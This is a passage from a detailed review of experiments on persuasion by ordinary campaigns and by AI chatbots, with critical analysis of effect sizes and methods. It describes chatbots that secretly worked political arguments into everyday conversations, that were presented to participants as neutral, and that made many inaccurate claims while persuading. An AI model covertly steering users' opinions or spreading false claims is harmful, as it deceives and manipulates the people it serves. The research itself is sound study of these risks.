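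In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered the earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long survey about the user, and the third had neither. Participants rated the first two as much more personalised. They felt closer to the chatbot with each day, but equally so with all three versions, which suggests that repeated use mattered more than what the chatbot knew about them.

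After the first conversation, participants were less inclined to follow advice from either personalised version than from the non-personalised one, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The instructions to personalise may have made the chatbot's answers worse or more intrusive. Its memory can't have been the cause, because on the first day it had nothing to remember. The gap later narrowed for the version based on the survey.

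Exploratory results, which are more likely to be flukes, suggested that memory has an effect. People's rate of sharing personal information grew faster with the chatbot that remembered them. They also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions in a final task, but not more of its impossible ones. Akbulut and colleagues also summarise an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which found that access to past chats made people see a chatbot more as a friend and less as a tool, but did not make it more engaging. Neither result concerns political views, and five days is a short time to use a chatbot.

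Velez and colleagues tested political persuasion over a longer period. Participants first used an AI assistant for four weeks, and those who already used another AI could bring over a summary of their preferences. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during that time. Over the next eight weeks, the assistant worked arguments against participants' views on basic income into ordinary conversations, which moved their opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. A single survey conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved other participants' opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

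The familiar assistant brought up basic income only in passing, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned, whereas the survey chatbot talked about nothing else. The experiment shows that four weeks of acquaintance did not make up for so little exposure. It can't show whether familiarity itself makes an AI less persuasive, because it had no group in which an unfamiliar assistant brought up basic income in passing.

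To test whether knowing a user makes an assistant more persuasive, researchers could give all participants the same assistant for several months and randomly switch off its memory for half of them. The assistant would then argue openly with everyone about the same political question. If the users it remembered changed their views no more than the others, the personal data would not have made its arguments more persuasive. The data might still have made people more willing to listen, but researchers could detect this only if users were free to end the conversation.

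## The measured effects of ordinary campaigns

The third premise is that AI messages move people far more than existing methods of persuasion do. Testing it requires knowing how much letters, phone calls, canvassers and advertisements move people. Political scientists have run many randomised trials of all four, mostly in the United States. In general elections between the main parties' candidates, the average effects are close to zero.

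### Letters, calls and visits

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 49 field experiments, in which a real campaign contacts some voters and leaves others alone. They collected 40 and ran nine themselves. The table shows average effects in the 40 collected experiments, in percentage points of support for the campaign's side. The last column gives the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well.

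| Type of election and timing | Average effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primaries | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measures | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

The first row means that a campaign wins over about one in 800 of the voters it contacts shortly before a general election, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading.

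Few of the older trials had measured face-to-face conversations precisely, so Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. It first recruited voters for online surveys, which covered dozens of topics so that voters would be less likely to connect them with a later visit. Canvassers then gave each voter who came to the door either a political message or an unrelated one. For the political message, canvassers asked which issue mattered most to the voter and explained the candidates' records on it. Both groups included only voters who had come to the door, so people who were not at home could not dilute the effect.

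In the experiments that measured support during the last two months of the 2016 campaign, these conversations had no detectable effect on vote choice. Poor canvassing is an unlikely explanation, because the same organisation had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary. Its visits also raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly two points in 2016.

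Timing made a large difference. In late August 2016, Working America's visits raised support for Ohio's Democratic Senate candidate by 5.9 points. When the researchers surveyed the same voters again near election day, the effect had disappeared, and later canvassing in the same race had no measurable effect either. In an earlier trial, the effect of television advertisements for Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, also faded, from 5.4 points at first to nothing measurable a week later.

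### Advertisements

Kalla and Broockman had less evidence on television and online advertising. As The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* points out, no candidate will stop advertising to find out whether it works. Researchers can get around this by showing people extra advertisements. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) did this in 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign for *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. Each week, they showed a representative sample of Americans one or two current campaign advertisements or, in the control group, one for car insurance. Participants then rated the candidates and said how they would vote.

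Across 59 experiments with 49 advertisements and 34,000 people, the average advertisement moved ratings of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues' much larger set of experiments gave almost the same figure for vote choice, 0.8 percentage points, for advertisements in the 2020 presidential race.

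One pollster compared trials like these to testing the health effects of a single potato chip. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a sustained campaign instead. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on online advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. It aimed the advertisements at people who seemed persuadable and withheld them from a random control group. The analysis covered two million voters. Facebook could find about 60% of the people Acronym wanted to reach, and those people saw an average of 754 advertisements each.

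American voter records show who voted but not for whom, so the researchers could measure only turnout. The programme's average intent-to-treat effect was −0.06 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant, and the researchers chose to divide voters this way after seeing early-voting data but before seeing the final turnout figures.

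Even if both changes are real, they were expensive. Acronym spent $4.46 on each person it reached, so targeting 1,000 Biden leaners and 1,000 Trump leaners would cost about $5,400. Four more Biden leaners and three fewer Trump leaners would vote. If all seven would have voted the way they leaned, Biden's lead would grow by seven votes, at about $760 each. This estimate leaves out anyone who switched candidates, because the trial could not detect switching.

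*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that removed political advertisements, whereas the usual design adds them. For six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta replaced political advertisements with other ones in the Facebook or Instagram feeds of randomly chosen participants. The samples included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. An average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political advertisements a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge or polarisation.

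Allcott and colleagues detected no effect on vote choice, but they could rule out only changes larger than about 2.7 percentage points in the margin between Trump and Biden. A smaller change could still decide a close state, since Biden won Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin by less than one point each. The study also could not rule out that the advertisements won up to 30 votes per $1,000 spent, five times an earlier estimate for television.

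The trial was also a limited test of persuasion, because nearly half of the presidential advertisements asked for donations, only about a quarter tried to persuade, and most went to people who already supported the party. It is better evidence of how campaigns used Facebook than of how much advertising there could achieve.

### Why the effects are small

Party loyalty is probably the most important reason. Americans' views on issues increasingly match those of their party, so few voters have a strong reason to leave it. A leaflet describing a Democratic candidate's popular policies mostly confirms Democrats' existing views and gives Republicans little reason to change sides.

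Voters have also heard most of the arguments by election day. Kalla and Broockman argue that a leaflet is unlikely to make someone remember a fact they haven't retained after weeks of news coverage. Early in a campaign, a message can still draw attention to something people haven't been thinking about. That advantage disappears once opponents and journalists have brought up everything else, which would explain why the August visits in Ohio worked at first.

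People also ignore many political messages. Acronym's promoted news stories on Facebook drew about one click per 100 appearances, and its videos played for at least two seconds just 53% of the time. But inattention cannot be the main reason for the field experiments' results, since talking to people on their doorstep worked no better than sending them letters.

Competition between campaigns isn't enough to explain the results either. Most of the primaries and ballot measures in Kalla and Broockman's analysis were competitive, yet persuasion worked better in these contests, where voters can't simply follow their party. But the comparison isn't an experiment, and voters have usually heard less about a ballot measure than about a presidential candidate. This makes it hard to separate the effect of missing party labels from the effect of having less information.

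### Where campaigns persuade more

About half of the ballot-measure results come from Rogers and Middleton's study of mailings. In ten of the study's twelve contests, the mailings moved the vote by 1.6 to 2.8 points. A referendum on the tram line would be more like these contests than like a presidential election. A chatbot that added three points of support for the tram would do slightly better than a good leaflet, but that effect would fall well short of the third premise.

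Unfamiliar candidates give campaigns a similar opportunity. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's canvassers talked to voters about the races for president and the Senate, and left leaflets about the races for governor and the state Supreme Court. The leaflets raised support for the favoured Supreme Court candidate, who had no party label on the ballot, by about nine points. The estimated effect in the governor's race, where candidates had party labels, was under four points and could be due to chance. Some people may have answered the survey with the leaflet in front of them, so the effect in the voting booth was probably smaller.

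Kalla and Broockman also found exceptions in general elections when campaigns made an unusual effort to identify persuadable voters. In Oregon in 2008, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters to find those who agreed with it. It then sent them letters saying that the Republican senator did not consistently share their view, which many had not known. The letters moved the vote by 3.9 points. This method is hard to use widely because most voters don't answer surveys. An AI system with access to people's private messages might be able to identify these voters without a survey, so this is one case where better prediction could make an old technique more effective.

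In Ohio and North Carolina, Working America used its first experiments to find groups that responded well, then concentrated on them. In Ohio's presidential race, this appears to have added about 2.8 points among the voters it reached. The estimate comes from a comparison without random assignment, and Kalla and Broockman warn that it may be a fluke.

### Why surveys give larger effects than elections

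In *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change*, the Yale psychologist Hovland (1959) examined why experiments suggested that persuasion was powerful, while surveys of people who had lived through real campaigns suggested that it was weak. A version of this problem still affects the research. Hovland argued that the two methods measured persuasion in different situations. Experimenters had a captive audience and often measured opinions soon after the message. They also tended to choose issues on which people had no firm views. Outside the laboratory, people choose what to pay attention to, often favoring messages they already agree with.

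Experiments with captive audiences are now usually online surveys. Suppose a video adds three points of support for the tram among survey participants who watch it to the end and answer immediately. On social media, perhaps a third of the people who receive it watch it properly, which reduces the average effect to one point. If two thirds of that fades before the referendum, the video adds only a third of a point to the vote. The survey result was correct, but nine times as large as the campaign's effect on the vote.

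Survey participants may also guess what the researchers want to hear. Field experiments reduce this problem by separating the message from the questions, but many of them also rely on volunteers. Allcott and colleagues' Facebook sample consisted of those who remained from the 14.6 million users Meta had invited. Official turnout records and vote counts avoid this reliance on volunteers. Among the trials that Kalla and Broockman collected, those that assigned messages by whole voting precinct had an average effect of −0.02 points. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also used precinct results to test digital advertisements, which were shown more than 1.1 million times, and found a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

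Making people pay attention to a message and questioning them immediately afterward doesn't guarantee a large effect, however. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck did both and still found an effect of less than one point, probably because participants already knew a good deal about Trump and Clinton. Kalla and Broockman note that most survey experiments ask about issues instead of candidates, and usually take place outside an active campaign. The right comparison for a chatbot experiment on an unfamiliar policy is therefore other survey experiments on similar policies. Comparing it with canvassing in a presidential election would make even an ordinary message seem unusually persuasive.

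### Effects that cancel out

An average near zero could hide large effects in opposite directions. For example, opposing sides could both persuade people and cancel each other out, making a whole campaign look ineffective. But this doesn't explain the results of trials that randomly choose which individuals to contact. To cancel the effect there, an opponent would have to respond only to people in the treatment group, without knowing who they were.

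The other possibility is that the same message attracts some people and repels others. The North Carolina leaflets, which criticised the governor for supporting a law on which toilets transgender people could use, appeared to move Black voters towards his opponent and white voters away. The organisation had not expected this, and removed many white voters from its list after seeing the results.

Coppock and colleagues looked for such differences in the presidential race and found few. Effects were similar for Republicans, Democrats and independents, for attacks and positive advertisements, and in states with and without a close contest. The effects on vote choice had a standard deviation of about two points across experiments, enough for a few advertisements to do much better than average. But this variation could be chance, and Hewitt and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of only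 0.3 points for the 2020 race. Neither result rules out differences by personality or interest in politics, which Coppock and colleagues did not test.

### Small effects in close elections

Small effects can decide a close election. If a campaign moves one voter in 800 from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by a quarter of a percentage point, which is more than Kennedy's margin in the 1960 national popular vote. But the campaign would have to reach every voter to achieve this, and the data are equally consistent with no effect.

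A whole campaign may also have a larger effect than any one of its messages. Coppock and colleagues measured the effect of one extra advertisement on people who had probably seen many already. They found no clear difference between closely contested states and other states, although people in contested states see far more advertisements. This suggests that the effect of each additional advertisement may shrink only slowly. Acronym's trial, with 754 advertisements per person, is the best test so far of whether many small effects add up, but it measured only turnout. A comparable trial could test this for vote choice. The answer matters more for the strong version of the claim than for a close election.

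## Persuasion by chatbots in experiments

The third premise is that AI messages change people's opinions far more than existing forms of persuasion do. Researchers have tested chatbots mostly in online surveys, so the fair comparison is with the effect of a leaflet or video in the same kind of survey.

### From written messages to conversations

In the early experiments, people read a text written by a language model. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found that such texts moved support for a policy by two to four points on a 100-point scale. Texts by ordinary people with no training in persuasion did about as well, so a campaign could have used the model to produce leaflets faster but not to make them more persuasive.

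In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a chatbot discuss conspiracy theories with people who believed in them. The conversations weakened those beliefs, although many psychologists had thought such people almost immune to evidence. The three researchers then worked with Lin and others to test whether a chatbot could also change people's opinions of politicians.

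The researchers on that project told *Nature*'s referees that the effects on conspiracy beliefs were about as large as those they later found in the Canadian and Polish elections, and far larger than those in the American one. Their reply is in the published peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). Debunking is probably easier because the facts support the chatbot's case, whereas in an election both candidates have some facts in their favour.

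### What happens in a trial

Lin and colleagues' American trial is typical in most respects. In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 people from two online panels rated their preference between Harris and Trump from 0 to 100 and said how likely they were to vote. Each also picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate and wrote a few sentences about it.

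The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a pro-Harris or a pro-Trump chatbot, which received these answers and could search the web. The participant and chatbot exchanged three rounds of messages in about eight minutes, with the participant writing around 30 words per message. Afterwards, participants answered the main questions again.

Many trials also have a placebo group, a control group that watches or discusses something unrelated. The three election trials had no such group and compared two chatbots that argued for opposite sides. Suppose the average rating of the tram is 50 after a conversation with a pro-tram chatbot and 46 after one with an anti-tram chatbot. Without a placebo group, nobody can tell whether this four-point gap arose because each chatbot moved opinion by two points or because one moved it by four. Half the gap is a reasonable guess for each chatbot's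 effect.

### Three elections and a ballot measure

The table shows the gaps that Lin and colleagues found when they did not restrict the chatbots' arguments.

| Trial | People compared | Gap between opposing chatbots, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 766 | 10.0 |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | 523 | 9.9 |
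| Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs, 2024 (people without strong views) | 193 | 22.7 |

News reports cited other figures, such as the 3.9 points by which likely Trump voters moved towards Harris. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* also reports that likely Harris voters moved 1.51 points towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot. Both figures are before-and-after changes among the people with the most room to move. Many of them started at the end of the scale, where any change caused by a careless second answer would look like persuasion. The gap between the two chatbot groups doesn't have this problem, because careless answers should be equally common in both.

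Among people in Canada and Poland who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate, the share who would vote for that candidate rose by roughly ten percentage points. Lin and colleagues suggest that the American effects were smaller partly because participants had already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. They also suggest that the American chatbots may have had more trouble winning over the other candidate's supporters because they had to discourage those same people from voting.

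Attempts to discourage opponents from voting hardly changed their stated likelihood of doing so, while each chatbot raised that likelihood by about 2.5 points among its own candidate's supporters. The explanation based on familiarity fits the results of ordinary campaigns, which also persuade least in presidential elections. It also fits an exploratory result from the trials, that people heavily involved in politics moved less than others. People who trusted AI moved more.

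The Massachusetts trial, with about 500 people, had a control chatbot for participants with strong views. Compared with that control, a chatbot that argued for legalisation raised support among strong opponents by 14.8 points, and one that argued against it lowered support among strong supporters by 5.6 points. Only 99 strong opponents took part, so the true effect on them could be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. Their support for legalising drugs in general also rose by about 7.6 points, a result of borderline statistical significance, so the effect may have extended beyond this proposal. Their views on legalising cannabis did not measurably change.

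### What was left after a month

Lin and colleagues questioned 84% of the American participants again, on average 41 days later, and report that about a third of the effect remained. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* cites this figure as evidence that the changes were not fleeting. The figure comes from a regression that estimates how much of each person's immediate change was still present at the follow-up, not from a new comparison of the two chatbot groups. The estimate was 0.34, where 1 would mean that all of the change remained and 0 that none did.

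Careless answers could produce such a result even if the chatbot had no lasting effect. Suppose a voter's real position is 60, but she marks 55 before the conversation, then 60 after it and 60 again a month later. Her ratings look like a five-point change that lasted in full, although the chatbot did nothing. Lin and colleagues adjust for the first rating, but that doesn't solve the problem, because the second rating still contains information about her real position that the first one missed. They also tested their method on simulated data, but added random error only to the final rating, so they could not have detected this flaw.

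Comparing the two groups directly avoids this. After a month, the gap in candidate preference was about a quarter of its original size and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share choosing Harris was still three percentage points higher in the pro-Harris group than in the pro-Trump group, a borderline significant difference, but the share choosing Trump was the same in both. Some of the effect may have lasted, but the trial was too small to show it.

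### Facts, true and false

In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some chatbots not to use facts or evidence. This cut the gap between opposing chatbots by well over half in both countries, by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland. In Poland, they also tested a version that did not tailor its arguments to the participant and another that had no advice on how to persuade. Each reduced the gap by less than two points, which could be due to chance.

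One referee objected that the no-facts instructions also ruled out rationality and critical thinking, and called them "extremely lobotomizing". The researchers replied with samples of what the chatbots wrote. One chatbot compared Mark Carney, the Liberal candidate, to a captain steering a ship through rough water and then to a skilled gardener. The samples are fluent, so the instructions had not made the chatbots incoherent. But the restricted chatbots also did much less to anticipate objections, so missing facts may not be the only reason they were less persuasive.

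Many of the chatbots' claims were also wrong, and the pro-Trump chatbot made more of these than the pro-Harris one. Lin and colleagues had an AI system from Perplexity rate the accuracy of each message from 0 to 100. By their estimates, the pro-Trump chatbot's first messages scored about 35 points lower than the pro-Harris chatbot's, and the gap narrowed to about nine points by the last messages. Twelve other models showed the same imbalance when they answered a sample of the participants' opening statements. The chatbots for right-leaning candidates were also less accurate in Canada and Poland.

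The automated fact-checker agreed well with professional fact-checkers on a set of 207 news articles. About 800 Democrats and Republicans also tended to agree, though not very strongly, with its verdicts on all 80 chatbot statements they were shown, averaging 4.4 on a six-point scale. The published examples suggest that it marks messages down for one-sidedness as well as error. It gave 25 out of 100 to a message crediting Trump's tax reforms and focus on jobs with economic growth, partly because the growth had begun under Obama. It gave 0 to a message praising Harris's transparency, calling the message "heavily biased". The imbalance between the chatbots is probably real, but the scores don't measure how many statements were false.

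Inaccuracy did not visibly make the chatbots more persuasive. The pro-Trump chatbot was no more persuasive than the pro-Harris one, and less accurate conversations did not change more minds. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Another referee wondered whether polite and fairly accurate chatbots might compare well with cable news or the theories of friends and relatives. The researchers then removed the word "threat" from the paper's abstract.

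### Chatbots against a campaign video

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested chatbots and a campaign video in the same trial, whereas Lin and colleagues did not test advertisements themselves. The study covered seven models and had 19,145 participants across two trials. Kalla had earlier worked with Broockman on the field experiments that found almost no effect from campaign contact in general elections.

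In the first trial, in August 2025, some participants considered whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Each watched an unrelated video, watched a 30- to 60-second video of someone arguing in favour, or talked to a chatbot that made the same case. Compared with the unrelated video, the persuasive video raised the share who agreed by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3. The chatbots were about 50% more effective, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

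The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker. Participants were supposed to see a video against raising it to $15 an hour, but a technical fault left them with a blank page. Chen and colleagues therefore took the video's effect from one of their earlier studies, where it was 9.7 points. They adjusted this for differences between the two groups of participants and arrived at 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. They describe those differences as small, yet the adjustment removes about 40% of the video's effect. Without it, the chatbots' lead would fall from 7.7 points to 3.9.

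The second trial, in November 2025, tested newer models and had no video. The chatbots argued against whatever view the participant held. The table shows each model's effect in percentage points.

| Trial | Model | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| August | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| August | GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| August | Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
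| November | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| November | GPT-5 | 15.8 | 14.5 |
| November | Gemini 3 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| November | Grok 4 | 12.0 | 10.7 |

Anthropic's Claude models came first every time, and xAI's Grok came last in all but one comparison. The November figures for immigration are very uncertain, because the effect depended heavily on which side the chatbot took. Across both issues, chatbots were more persuasive when they argued for the policy than against it. Differences between the participants may explain this more than the models do, since the chatbots argued for a policy only with people who opposed it and against it only with people who supported it.

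Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. The table can't establish this, because Grok 4 took part in both trials and did worse in the second, which suggests that the second was harder. Their other evidence is that an older Claude model did no better than human campaign messages in their earlier study. This compares results from different studies, though the set-ups were similar. By late 2026, all seven models were well behind the best, so the results may understate how persuasive current models can be.

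Half of the chatbots in both trials had instructions to persuade with information, which had worked best in a larger 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. In these trials the instructions made no difference overall. They seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. This may still be consistent with the Canadian and Polish results, since a chatbot may need some facts to be persuasive but gain nothing from being told to add more.

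Chen and colleagues also looked for tactics associated with larger changes of opinion. Urging people to act, for instance by calling their state representative, had the strongest association, while citing sources and numbers had almost none. But a chatbot may urge action only once the user has started to agree, so the appeal may result from persuasion rather than cause it.

### Do chatbots beat advertisements?

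Vargiu and Nai, who wrote the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, also refereed the paper by Lin and colleagues. In their first report, they called research on the small effects of campaigns "rather off scope" for a study of conversations. They later accepted the comparison, and they write in their commentary that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale" from advertising. 404 Media puts the American effect at four times that of video advertisements.

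That ratio compares the Trump voters who heard the case for Harris with everyone who saw an advertisement. A fairer comparison uses vote choice among all participants. The gaps were 3.06 points in the Harris vote and 2.22 in the Trump vote, and halving them suggests each chatbot moved the vote by 1.1 to 1.5 points. In similar surveys, advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 presidential races moved the vote by 0.7 to 0.8 points. By this estimate, the chatbots were one and a half to two times as effective, close to the ratio in the immigration trial. Lin and colleagues told a referee that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the United States.

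The chatbots also had much more time. The median conversation in the immigration trial took seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words. At a normal speaking pace, a video of 30 to 60 seconds contains about 75 to 150 words. Nobody watched several minutes of video or read a 600-word leaflet, so the trial can't show whether conversation is a better method or just a longer one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear advantage for dialogue over a single generic message, which gives some reason to doubt that the exchange itself adds much.

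Which explanation is right hardly matters for someone already willing to talk about politics with a chatbot, but it matters a great deal for a campaign, which can buy a 30-second television ad but can't buy seven turns of conversation with a voter. One referee pointed out that people who sign up for surveys and agree to chat with an AI may be unusually open to its arguments. Lin and colleagues agreed, and added that it would be "a major challenge" to get voters to talk to such a chatbot, particularly supporters of the other side, whose views shifted the most.

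It is less clear whether participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) reports that they did, but the paper's supplement says that the American participants read beforehand that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental" and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They learned only afterwards that it had instructions to persuade them. Many probably guessed within a message or two. If they did not, the trial measured the effect of an adviser they thought was impartial, which models a secretly biased assistant well but a campaign's official chatbot poorly.

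All these trials also rely on what people say. Lin and colleagues told participants about the persuasion before election day so that it would not affect real votes. Chen and colleagues asked for opinions immediately after the conversation and counted anyone who agreed at all as a supporter, so a person who moved only from neutral to slight agreement counted as a new supporter. If people gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, this would raise the figures for both the video and the chatbots, so it would affect the size of each effect more than the ratio between them.

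In the immigration trial, an ordinary video of less than a minute raised support by 13.5 points, and the chatbots raised it by 20. Mailings in actual ballot-measure campaigns usually moved the vote by only about two or three points, so most of the chatbots' effect probably came from the policy and the survey setting rather than from anything special about AI. The chatbots' effect was about 50% larger than the video's. If that advantage carried over to a presidential election, a message that now moves the vote by 0.8 points would move it by 1.2. That could decide a very close race, but it is far less than the strong version of the claim requires from each conversation, unless the effects of many conversations add up.

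## What makes a model more persuasive

By late 2026, the best AI systems were much more capable than any chatbot in these experiments. If persuasiveness rises with general ability, as the strong version of the claim assumes, the measured effects understate how persuasive the newer systems are. Testing that assumption requires finding out why some models persuade better than others.

### Nineteen models and 707 issues

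*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. They could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The statements covered 707 issues, so the results depend much less on the choice of issue than they would in a trial on one or two policies.

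The average effect across all the set-ups tested was 9.4 points on the agreement scale, which is not the same as 9.4 points of vote share. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the effect of a conversation with the same model was 3.6 points larger. The message therefore had roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation, and most people can read 200 words in about a minute. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

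The table shows how much each change to the chatbot added.

| Change | Effect without it, in points | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Post-training for persuasion, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal data about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

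The first row measures a model's size by the computing power used to train it. Persuasiveness rises logarithmically with size, so each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points. A model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the best model in early 2025 would gain 3.2 points. Doubling the effect of 10.6 points through size alone would take almost seven tenfold increases, or several million times the computing power. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the data and leaves out every other way of improving a model. Among commercial models, which their developers had trained in different ways, size had no reliable connection with persuasiveness.

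An earlier experiment by Hackenburg's group had already found diminishing returns to model size. As Chen and colleagues note, it compared 24 models but gave each participant only one message to read. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller, and most of their advantage came from writing coherently and staying on the subject. Once a model does both reliably, it has little more to gain from improving at them. Size may matter more in conversation, because keeping track of someone's objections is harder than writing one good paragraph.

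Post-training increased the persuasiveness of weaker models more than size did. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods. The first trained models to imitate conversations that had changed people's minds, and it produced no detectable gain. The second trained a separate model on about 56,000 conversations to predict which replies would persuade, and the chatbot then sent its highest-scoring draft. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about six points to about nine, and this increase is presumably the source of the study's headline figure of 51%. It also made the small model as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger system.

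OpenAI achieved a bigger gain, perhaps without trying to. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. That is slightly more than the curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The cause is unknown because OpenAI has not disclosed everything it changed. But a company could evidently make its chatbot much more persuasive in an ordinary update without noticing.

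These results complicate the worry about a single controller. If persuasiveness depended mainly on size, only a few companies and governments could afford the most persuasive model. But post-training can make a laptop-sized model competitive with a commercial one, so many more groups could have a persuasive model, including the controller's opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that post-training could also concentrate persuasive power if one organisation finds a much better method and keeps it to itself.

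### More claims and more errors

The researchers also gave the models one of eight instructions on how to argue. Telling them to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can" produced. Two methods that many campaigners favour did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and exchanges personal stories.

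Hackenburg and colleagues think a model's persuasiveness depends mainly on how many checkable claims it makes, such as a statistic or a statement about what a law does. They counted these claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim went with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise. Across all the randomised conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

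The number of claims explains some of the gains much better than others. Post-training the open models added 2.3 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about a third of a point, so the method must have improved something else, perhaps the choice of argument or the tone. The researchers also randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also sound more confident or write longer replies, and either could persuade people.

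Accuracy usually fell as the number of claims rose. An AI fact-checker, whose scores agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the model was told to use facts and 78% under the other instructions. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor. GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older.

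Falsehood itself doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Lin and colleagues also found no sign in their election trials that inaccurate conversations changed more minds. The inaccuracy more likely arises because a model asked for a great many facts runs out of true ones that help its case, or starts to get them wrong. A more persuasive model doesn't have to be less accurate, either. When the researchers gave open models identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A campaign worried about being caught lying could probably remove many of the false claims without losing much persuasive effect.

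The researchers estimated how far a persuader could shift opinion by combining the best model, instruction, post-training and use of personal data. They chose the combination using one part of the data and measured its effect on another, so that chance results would not inflate the estimate. The effect was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. Under these conditions, the chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims in nine minutes, compared with about one in the average conversation.

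### Two studies that disagree

The same instruction did not increase persuasion overall in Chen and colleagues' trials, and it made GPT-5 much less persuasive. In the earlier of the two trials, it had also reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

One possible reason is that the instruction displaced tactics that worked better. Without it, the models mixed facts with moral appeals, and GPT-5 urged people to act unusually often, which was the tactic associated with the largest changes of opinion. The choice of issues may also matter. Chen and colleagues tested only two, and many Americans have heard the main facts about the minimum wage, whereas many of Hackenburg's 707 statements were about policies that participants had probably never considered. New facts should change opinions more on such policies. Either way, telling a model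 to use more facts works less generally than the British results suggest, and a persuader would have to test the instruction on each new model.

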